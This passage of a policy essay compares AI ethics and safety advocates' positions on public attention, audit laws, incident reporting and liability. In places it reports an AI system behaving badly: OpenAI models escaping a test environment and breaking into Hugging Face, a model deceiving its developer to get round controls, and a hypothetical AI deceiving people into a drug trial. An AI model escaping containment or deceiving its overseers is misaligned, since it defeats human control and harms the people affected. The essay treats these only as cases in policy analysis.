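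Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short lead texts, about AI as a threat to humanity, present harms such as bias, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

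The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause present harms rose rather than fell, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 increase was no longer significant after correcting for the 69 hypotheses across the three studies.

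One result fits the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction. But in the larger third experiment the difference was a non-significant 0.11 points in the opposite direction, so the drop may have been chance. People considered present harms more likely than existential ones whatever they had read.

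These are the best experiments on the question, and they count against the idea that frightening headlines make the public indifferent to bias or lost jobs. But they measure what people think after reading five headlines, while the distraction argument is partly about years of coverage. Participants also rated each risk separately, so they could rate every risk highly, whereas an editor has to choose which stories go on the front page. Emma Hoes stated the conclusion cautiously, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

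An earlier and much smaller experiment went further. Friedrich surveyed 82 students for a four-week course project in late 2023, varying whether questions about AI safety or about AI bias came first. Students who answered the safety questions first reported more support for policies against bias (a standardised effect of 0.23), and no measure of concern about bias fell. Asking about bias first had no significant effect on support for safety. Friedrich concluded that the two causes are allies in the competition for attention, but a sample of 82 students is weak evidence for this. He reports a correlation of 0.28 between the two concerns, and with so few students the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.47.

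The correlation itself is easier to believe, because a survey by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and psychology, found the same pattern across 16 worries about AI. Every pair was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation. Some of this may come from people who give high ratings on any questionnaire. Still, people who feared extinction did not worry less than others about discrimination, as they would if the public were divided like the experts.

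Newer work raises the question, awkward for the safety camp, of whether the public pays enough attention to extinction for it to distract from anything. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. Jobs and children were the strongest. Around 60% of people tell pollsters they are concerned about losing control of AI, but searches for "AI extinction" have stayed very low, even after the pause letter and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported that teenagers had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots.

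Two of the paper's authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, and they want to use everyday worries to create demand for rules that also address the larger dangers. Safety advocates who follow this advice will talk more about the ethics camp's subjects. That would make cooperation easier, but ethics advocates may ask whether their issues are included for their own sake, a question they could also ask about the Effective Altruism Forum essay. Few AI researchers put extinction first either. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from Responsible AI UK, reports that only 3% of 3,718 researchers named existential risk when asked what worried them most.

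### Searches, grants and committee time

The camps might compete for more than public opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, points out that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

An AI governance researcher, who disclosed working closer to the safety camp, looked for such effects in late 2023 and published the results in a forum post. One part used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in ethics topics, after allowing for general interest in AI. Most effects were indistinguishable from zero. A one-standard-deviation rise in searches about existential risk went with a rise of 0.4 in searches for Emily Bender and 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. It went with a fall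 of 0.1 for "AI ethics" and 0.3 for "copyright", though most copyright searches have nothing to do with AI.

Several leading ethics advocates also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the spring of 2023. The researcher admitted that the statistical model left out likely confounders. Bender may also have gained followers simply because journalists covering the extinction warnings needed a prominent sceptic. More attention to critics like her doesn't necessarily bring more attention to people wronged by a welfare agency's software.

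Grants also rose. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In October 2025 ten foundations announced Humanity AI, which will spend $500 million over five years on subjects including democracy, education and labour. bradleclerc compares that total with one year of grants from the largest safety funder, but the fairer comparison is between Humanity AI's $100 million a year and the $110–130 million that safety research received from all outside funders in 2024.

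Ethics groups might still have received even more money without extinction warnings. But the two camps draw on different donors, so a grant to one seldom takes money from the other. People who made fortunes in technology fund most independent safety research, while progressive foundations, such as Ford and MacArthur, fund much of the ethics work. bradleclerc thinks this arrangement also keeps the quarrel going, because each camp's best criticism of the other appeals to its own funders. It leaves little money for researchers whose work falls between the two camps. Safety funders might find a project that uses safety researchers' tools to look for racial bias inside a language model too political, and ethics funders might find it too technical.

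The distraction argument is most plausible for legislative time, because a committee has only so many days. Suppose a committee spends 20 hours a year on AI, all of them on present harms. If warnings of catastrophe raise the total to 30 hours, with 12 on catastrophe, present harms lose two hours. If the total rises to 40 and catastrophe still takes 12, present harms gain eight. Public concern about discrimination could stay the same in both cases, so opinion surveys can't distinguish them. That would require counting hearings, agency staff and the clauses of bills before and after the warnings, and allowing for everything else that changed when ChatGPT was released.

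The forum post offers two cases from the autumn of 2023 that point in opposite directions. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued after months of warnings about extinction, also addressed bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". At the Bletchley Park summit, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing international and domestic processes were the best place to deal with bias and misinformation. That was a sensible division of labour if those processes were making progress, but otherwise the summit's focus on existential risk was a distraction from those problems.

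## Audits and disclosure: do both camps want the same rules?

Most proposals for an alliance between the camps depend on the fact that people can want the same law for different reasons. Stix and Maas offered a theory of such cooperation in *Bridging the Gap* (2021), two years before the pause letter. They borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a practical rule without having to agree on why it is right.

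### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reason

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein developed the idea in the 1990s, largely to explain how judges with rival theories of law decide cases together. Judges who disagree about the purpose of free speech, for example, can still agree that a city may not ban a particular march. They would decide very few cases if they had to settle the theory first. Stix and Maas also mention the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which people from very different religious and political traditions supported without agreeing on where rights come from.

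Stix and Maas recommend such agreements when a dispute is unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. The dispute over whether humans could lose control of AI is unlikely to end soon. It is more debatable whether the shared problem is urgent, since an ethics advocate may see an urgent problem in hiring software and none in frontier models. Stix and Maas say they are assuming that AI policy is urgent, and they acknowledge that others may disagree.

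They suggested four subjects for cooperation: norms for publishing research that criminals or governments could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and tools that let authorities shape what people see and believe. They gave each camp its own reason to care. On the last subject, for example, one camp objects to companies that profit from watching and nudging people, while the other fears that a future generation could use AI to make its own values permanent.

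Stix and Maas offer weak evidence that unity helps. In 2003 a public row between two leading figures in nanotechnology left outsiders with a caricature of the field, which Stix and Maas regard as a missed opportunity to influence policy. They contrast it with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety standards for altering DNA, and with the scientists whose campaign against anti-ballistic missiles helped to bring about the 1972 treaty limiting them. But in both successes the scientists already shared a view of the danger, so neither involved two groups that feared different things.

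Stix and Maas acknowledge that allies who have never discussed their reasons may not know where they will disagree, so an agreement can collapse when the technology changes. They add that a quick deal on one policy can end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. For audits, the main drawback is vagueness. A certification scheme with named safety tests requires specific action, whereas a statement that "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" doesn't. Stix and Maas call a vague agreement the worst of both worlds, because people stop discussing their differences and get no policy in return.

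Audits and disclosure are on nearly every list of shared demands, including Arnold and Toner's. Existing laws are a way to find out whether these terms refer to particular rules or only to a broad principle.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Local Law 144, passed in late 2021 and enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results on their websites and tell applicants that they use the tool.

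The test compares the rates at which a tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that assesses 100 men and 100 women and selects 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

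The city did not adopt the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark. An employer whose tool selects women half as often as men satisfies Local Law 144 by publishing the figure. City guidance does not require employers to act on the result (*The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, National Law Review), although an applicant could still sue under ordinary discrimination law. The audits also cover only sex, race and ethnicity. A court let Derek Mobley's age claim against Workday go forward as a collective action, but an audit under this law would not have tested that claim. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that traces the omission of age and disability partly to industry lobbying.

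Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two firms buy the same program for scoring CVs, one that bases 60% of its decision on the score has to publish an audit, while one that bases 40% on the score and 60% on an interview does not have to.

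In the law's first months, 155 students acting as job seekers checked 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). An employer without a published audit hasn't necessarily broken the law, because it might not use such a tool or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance."

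Gerchick and colleagues, two of whom work at the American Civil Liberties Union, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some audits tested very little, and in some cases the auditor made up applicants' scores with a random number generator. Because the law lets employers pool their data, a company can rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants.

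Missing data is a bigger problem, since 83% of the audits lacked race or sex information for some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate falls to 45 out of 120 and the ratio to 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues applied this worst case to the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%. Even so, the law brought some disparities to light, since 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8.

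The city made little effort to check. Commissioner Mayuga told the city council that the enforcing agency was not an expert on AI or discrimination, had received no extra resources, and had received few complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Complaints may not have been reaching the agency. In a state audit of December 2025, 75% of test calls about the law to the city's hotline never got through to it, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that a new mayor has given the agency more money and staff, and that a new commissioner is taking a close interest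 in automated decisions.

### Illinois's audits of frontier developers

Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026 (WTTW, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026). From 2028, developers of frontier models must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The act defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers.

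Illinois requires each large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework", which explains how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does to prevent one. An auditor checks whether the company has written this document, kept it up to date and followed it. The auditor also assesses internal controls, such as whether the managers in charge have real authority, but will not necessarily test a model. The state does not set a limit on acceptable risk, so a company could set its own risk threshold very high, stay below it and pass. Zvi Mowshowitz's worry about Amodei's plan, that a careless company could fill in a meaningless risk report, applies here too.

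The rules on independence are stricter than the standard. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the findings. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and may forbid it to copy documents or take notes. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors know little about AI safety, and many safety researchers have no experience of formal audits or are too close to the companies. New York City's market is also small, with three firms producing more than half of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found.

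The two laws compare as follows. The fines for hiring tools come from New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021).

| | New York City, Local Law 144 | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must get an audit | Employers and employment agencies that use certain hiring or promotion tools | Developers of frontier models with revenue above $500 million |
| Standard | Selection rates and impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity, with no pass mark | The Act's rules on safety frameworks, including the company's duty to follow its own |
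| Who sees the result | The public, as a summary on the employer's website | The public and the state, as a summary and a redacted report |
| Penalty | $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, for each day of use | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

An auditor trained for one of these jobs could not do the other. The New York auditor needs applicants' records and knowledge of statistics, while the Illinois auditor needs access to an AI lab's internal documents and someone who understands how frontier models fail.

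Safety advocates drafting their own bills could still learn from ethics advocates' experience with New York City's Local Law 144, which leaves employers to decide whether the law applies to them. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching company websites because the city keeps no central collection of audits. They want future laws to require one, and to stop employers from replacing an old audit with a new one at the same web address. Illinois has avoided part of this problem, since developers must send the state a copy of each report and register with an agency that publishes their names. Its thresholds for revenue and computing power also leave less room for argument about who is covered than New York City's test, which depends on how much weight an employer gives to a score.

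### Disclosure in California and New York

Illinois's SB 315 builds on two earlier state laws that concentrate on disclosure, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Under both, companies must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but the state mostly relies on companies' own accounts of what they have done. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes Illinois's audits as a step from self-reporting to independent verification. Latham & Watkins compare the terms of the three laws, all of which Congress could still override.

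| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | The same | The same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger | As in New York |
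| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As in New York |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The European Commission's maximum fine of 3% of revenue would cost the same company about $15 million.

Some of the disclosures might help ethics advocates a little. In Illinois, for example, developers must state the intended uses of each new frontier model and any general restrictions on its use, and give the public a way to contact them. A researcher who found that recruiters were using a model for a purpose its developer had ruled out could point to that statement. But the risk reports, which are the substantive part of the law, cover only catastrophic risks.

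### What counts as an incident

All three states use the same definition of catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done something in particular, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. In Illinois, developers must report four kinds of incident:

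- harm that results when a catastrophic risk comes true
- theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that leads to death or injury
- loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury
- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly raises the risk of catastrophe

Real events that qualify are surprisingly hard to find. When OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, they injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage. Only the item on deception could apply, and OpenAI could dispute whether its models had deceived anyone and whether the risk of catastrophe had risen. Safety advocates have their own reasons to want a broader definition, since a developer might not have to report the incident that did most that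 year to make their fears look realistic.

The harms that concern the ethics camp fit the list much less well. Rejecting job applicants because of their race or age is not death, injury or damage to property, and neither is sending people false debts, as Australia's welfare agency did under Robodebt. The suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots would probably not count either, unless someone could show that the developer had lost control of the model.

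Adding "discriminatory decisions" to the list would not solve the problem, because discrimination by software seldom shows up as an event. Suppose 5,000 White and 5,000 Black applicants with similar qualifications apply for jobs, and a tool lets through 500 of the White applicants and 350 of the Black ones. The impact ratio is 0.7. At the White applicants' rate, the tool would have let through another 150 Black applicants, but nobody can pick those 150 out of the 4,650 it rejected. The employer has no single incident to report within 72 hours. The bias shows up only in the totals, which is why New York City requires yearly statistics, but yearly averages would be of little use for a model that escapes containment once.

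The two kinds of disclosure also have different audiences. Job applicants need to know that an employer is using software to evaluate them, ideally in time to object or ask for a human reviewer. An emergency agency needs to learn of serious incidents quickly and in confidence. Illinois exempts incident reports from its freedom of information law and will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2029. There are good security reasons for this, but it means outsiders cannot check what companies have reported.

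### Protecting people who test from outside

Researchers from both camps have cooperated more closely on protecting independent testers. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues published *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. (Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults.) They argued that AI companies' terms of service, which exist to prevent misuse, also deter honest researchers, who fear being sued or losing their accounts. They asked companies to promise not to take legal action against testers who act in good faith, and to protect those testers from losing access to the systems.

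More than 100 people signed an accompanying open letter when it appeared. Two of them, Deborah Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, were complaining two months later that safety groups were distracting Washington from present harms, so even critics of those groups could support the safe harbour.

A year later Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues went further in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, a programme at each company to receive the reports, and a shared system for passing them on, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others. This time the authors came from both camps. Alondra Nelson had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and Rumman Chowdhury had run Twitter's team on the ethics of machine learning. Markus Anderljung came from the Centre for the Governance of AI,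 which works mainly on risks from advanced models.

This rule is probably the best example of the kind of agreement Stix and Maas had in mind. A tester can use the same form to report that a chatbot gives instructions for making a nerve agent or that it ranks job applicants by race, and the same promise protects the tester in both cases. The rule is specific, and people can agree on it without deciding which flaw is worse.

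Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot, but outsiders can't test the private tool an employer uses to sort CVs. To find bias in that tool, they would need the employer's records, which Local Law 144 tries to make available. The 2024 and 2025 proposals are requests to companies rather than laws. SB 315 protects employees who raise the alarm about catastrophic risk, but not outside researchers. Extending that protection to researchers would be an easy joint demand.

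### One statute or two

Both camps want testers protected, but otherwise they mean different things by "audits" and "disclosure." Under existing laws, the two kinds of audit involve different companies, evidence and experts. Even a very strong version of SB 315 would not help a rejected job applicant, and enforcing Local Law 144 well would do nothing to stop a model from escaping.

A legislature can still put both kinds of rule into one statute. The European Union's AI Act has one set of duties for high-risk uses and another for general-purpose models. In Illinois, Representative Didech's proposed *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* would combine child protection plans for chatbots with incident reports and outside audits of frontier developers. But a state can also address the two separately, as Illinois has shown. Since January 2026, its human rights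 law has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use AI, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Most people in the ethics camp would consider this better than New York City's law, because it bans the discrimination instead of requiring a ratio.

The main advantage of a single statute would be that the same institutions could enforce both sets of rules. Arnold and Toner suggest an AI equivalent of the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Such a board could discipline an audit firm that makes up applicants' scores, or one that approves a laboratory's safety framework without proper scrutiny. A joint regulator might also have the expertise that New York City's consumer agency lacked, although its staff would have to divide their time between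 the two kinds of audit.

The main disadvantage of a combined bill is that it draws more opposition. Only a few companies train models large enough to fall under SB 315, but every legislator's district has employers that use hiring software. If safety advocates added employer audits to a frontier bill, business groups that might otherwise have ignored it would oppose it.

An easier addition would be to require large frontier developers to test their general-purpose models for bias in uses such as hiring and publish the results. These companies already face audits and publish a report with each model, so the clause would not create a new group of opponents. It would not cover specialised hiring tools or welfare agencies. Auditors would also need expertise in bias testing, whereas SB 315 requires only experience in frontier model safety.

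Without a clause like that, an ethics group gets almost nothing directly from endorsing a bill like SB 315, and the same is true of a safety group that endorses a better Local Law 144. The two groups could still trade support for each other's bills, but one would usually have to go first and trust the other to back the next bill. This differs from the incompletely theorized agreement that Stix and Maas describe, in which both sides get what they want when the law passes.

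## Liability: one demand with two purposes

Liability rules determine who pays when something goes wrong, and they come closer than audits to the kind of agreement Stix and Maas described. One rule could in principle cover both a job applicant rejected by a biased tool and a company hacked by an escaped model. Arnold and Toner think the camps already agree "in broad strokes" that developers of unreasonably risky or harmful AI should pay for the damage. They add that unclear liability has long held back cybersecurity, since nobody has much incentive to make a technology safe when it is unclear who is responsible for its failures.

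But the camps want liability for different reasons. Ethics advocates mostly want redress for people whom a system has already harmed, while safety advocates mostly want deterrence, meaning that the prospect of large bills makes companies take fewer risks. A successful lawsuit usually does some of both. However, some harms are too large for any company to pay for and others are too hard for a victim to prove, and these problems need different laws.

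### Negligence, defects and tigers

Under negligence law, an injured person has to prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a driver who hits someone with an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large car or should have made the trip at all. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers the same way. If OpenAI ran the standard tests on a model and somebody then bypassed its safeguards to run a huge scam, OpenAI would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

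Product liability is about the product more than the seller's conduct. A manufacturer is liable if a defect, such as a bad design or a missing warning, makes the product unreasonably dangerous. For bad designs, American courts often expect the claimant to show that a safer design was reasonably available. That can be hard even for a simple product like a ladder, and for a language model the claimant may have to show that different training would have prevented one particular conversation. Courts have also had to consider whether software is a product.

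Under strict liability, someone who blasts rock with dynamite or keeps a pet tiger has to pay for the resulting injuries, however careful they were. American courts reserve this rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities, and Weil wants them to treat frontier AI development as one.

The law also has to decide whether the developer, the deployer or both are liable. A developer can usually fix a fault once for everybody, while a deployer decides whether to use the system on people and is often the only party the victim has dealt with. A rejected job applicant, for example, knows the employer's name but may never learn the vendor's. If both are liable, they will probably blame each other, but the victim can collect from whichever one has money.

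### When the company can't pay

Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets releases a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so even under strict liability its expected payment is 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million. Other people bear the remaining 95% of the expected harm.

Now suppose the company could halve the risk by spending $800 million. This would reduce the expected harm by $5 billion but the company's expected payment by only $250 million, so a company that cared only about money wouldn't do it. It would also have no financial reason to care whether the catastrophe cost $1 trillion or $10 trillion, since either would bankrupt it.

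*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Tsalidis, 2026), a Future of Life Institute document, calls for strict liability when the most powerful AI systems cause catastrophes, and warns that the losses could be too large for any victim, deployer or insurer to bear. If so, the developer probably couldn't bear them either. Strict liability would make the case easier to win, but the expected payment in the example would still be at most $0.5 billion.

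One fix, proposed by Weil (2024) in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, is to require developers to carry liability insurance that scales with the dangerous capabilities of their models. If the company in the example needed $200 billion of cover, an insurer would expect to pay out $2 billion and would charge at least that much. Halving the risk could then cut the premium by $1 billion, more than the precaution's $800 million cost, if the company could convince the insurer that the risk had fallen. A company that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not release the model.

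Insurers may not want to cover the extreme risks of frontier AI. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) argues that traditional insurance can't handle them and suggests catastrophe bonds to cover the gap. Investors in these bonds earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

The other repair is punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation. Nobody can collect after a large enough catastrophe, so Weil wants courts to charge companies for the risk when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI system that deceives people into joining a drug trial, where 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, for a total of $10 million in compensation. If the jury also found that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $2 billion, each victim would receive another $20 million.

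American courts would resist this. They normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has suggested that awards of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. Weil's example uses a multiple of 200. He thinks state courts could change the doctrine on malice and recklessness, but that legislation is more likely.

The scheme also works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. To bear the whole expected harm, the company with $50 billion would need to expect another $9.5 billion in punitive damages. If it had a 50% chance of a near miss, an award of $19 billion would be enough. If the chance was 10%, the award would have to be $95 billion, more than the company has. Taking everything it owned would raise its expected payment to only about $5.5 billion. Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents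 without doing much about the large one. Weil acknowledged this danger in a discussion with readers of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

### When the victim can't prove it

Discrimination cases usually have the opposite problem. The hiring tool described earlier rejects 4,650 Black applicants, 150 of whom it would have let through if it had treated them like White applicants. If each of those 150 lost $20,000 in pay, the total is $3 million, which a company with $50 billion could easily pay. But none of them can show that they are among the 150. American civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and the chance that bias made the difference for any one rejected applicant is 150 in 4,650, or about 3%. If all 4,650 sued separately, every one could lose.

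A class action solves part of this problem, because a group can rely on statistics. That is one reason it mattered that Derek Mobley's age claim against Workday could go forward collectively. But the employer or the vendor holds the data. Claimants need a right to see it and a rule that shifts the burden of proof to the company once they have shown a suspicious pattern. American discrimination law already makes employers justify a practice once claimants show that it harms one group more than others, but claimants need the data to show this.

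The legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa proposed a stronger rule in *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention* (2020). If an employer failed to audit its automated hiring system and correct any bias, courts could treat that failure as initial evidence of intentional discrimination. Ajunwa also suggested giving applicants access to the information the system used about them, and imposing a duty of care on the makers of hiring systems as well as employers.

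The European Commission proposed help of this kind in September 2022, in a draft AI Liability Directive. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a duty of care, and the breach had probably influenced what the system did, the court would have presumed a causal link unless the company rebutted it. The Commission gave discrimination in recruitment as an example of the claims it wanted to make easier. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement.

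The EU still has the revised Product Liability Directive, which it adopted in 2024. The directive covers software and has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions. It compensates people for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for discrimination, so a family suing over a chatbot could use it but a rejected applicant could not.

Strict liability would help with only part of the problem of proof. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, notes that many scholars favour it because AI systems are so opaque that victims can seldom prove carelessness or a defect. But a rejected job applicant would still have to show that the tool's bias, and not a weaker CV, was the reason they got no interview. Geistfeld also thinks these scholars underrate the effects of insurance costs, which might leave victims worse off.

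Safety advocates have their own reason to support victims' rights to evidence. Under Weil's scheme, no court can punish a company for a near miss until an injured person sues and shows that an AI system caused the injury. If victims can't get the logs, the company never pays for the larger risk that its accident revealed.

### The Character.AI cases

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, has faced some of the best-known lawsuits over harm from chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google in 2024. She alleged that Character.AI did not alert her or offer help when he expressed suicidal thoughts (Los Angeles Times, *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets*, 2026).

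The companies argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, declined to accept that argument at an early stage of the case and let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's complaint concerned its design rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed. The ruling helped other families, although it was preliminary and came from one trial judge.

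No jury decided the case. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle five families' suits for undisclosed sums. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, citing Reuters, points out that no court has established that the chatbots caused the deaths. It also reports that the companies had neither completed nor paid the settlements when Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

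The company estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to its technology. When the company filed for bankruptcy, it was still looking for a buyer for the chat service itself, which it said it would close if nobody made a workable offer. The families now have to compete with other creditors, and a parent's claim generally ranks no higher than a supplier's. If a bankrupt company has $40 million left for creditors who are owed $100 million, each gets 40 cents on the dollar.

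The bankruptcy had causes besides the lawsuits. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that the company was losing $8–9 million a month and also blamed the price of computing power and staff. The families may still get money from Google, since the bankruptcy doesn't automatically end their claims against it. The case still complicates the division between catastrophic harms that nobody can pay for and everyday harms that nobody can prove, because a company can run out of money long before it causes a catastrophe. Compulsory insurance, which Weil recommends mainly to deter catastrophes, would also have protected these families.

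### The bills in Congress

The *AI LEAD Act*, which U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025, would let people harmed by AI sue in federal court. A developer would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. Strict liability would apply only to the last.

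Some of the details would make defects easier to prove. A court could infer a defect if the accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and other causes did not fully explain it. A product that broke a relevant safety law would automatically count as defective, so any safety law won by either camp would be more useful in court. Companies could not use their terms and conditions to sign away users' rights.

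The Act's definition of AI covers almost any software that helps to make decisions, probably including a scheme as crude as Robodebt. Its definition of harm includes financial loss and emotional distress but doesn't name discrimination. An employer that used a hiring tool as its developer intended would usually not be liable under the Act, but it would still have to obey discrimination law. If the developer was insolvent, the deployer could have to pay in its place. That wouldn't help Garcia, because Character.AI both developed and deployed its chatbots. The Act has no section on insurance or punitive damages.

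Supporters of the AI LEAD Act came mostly from outside the two camps. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies* names twelve, including trial lawyers, parents' groups, child safety campaigners and one AI company, Bria AI. Neither DAIR nor the Future of Life Institute is among them. Encode AI, formerly Encode Justice, comes closest to linking the camps, having campaigned alongside the institute in 2023. Its representative compared the bill with Congress's failure to hold social media companies liable. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *AI LEAD Act*.

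OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face brought liability back to Congress that autumn. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley argued that AI developers should be liable for faulty products, as other manufacturers are (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). The White House preferred a "morally binding" pledge by the companies. Hawley then joined Chris Murphy, whose tweet about ChatGPT had irritated researchers in 2023, in a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Their bill includes criminal liability, which the Pro-Human AI Declaration also proposes for executives. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

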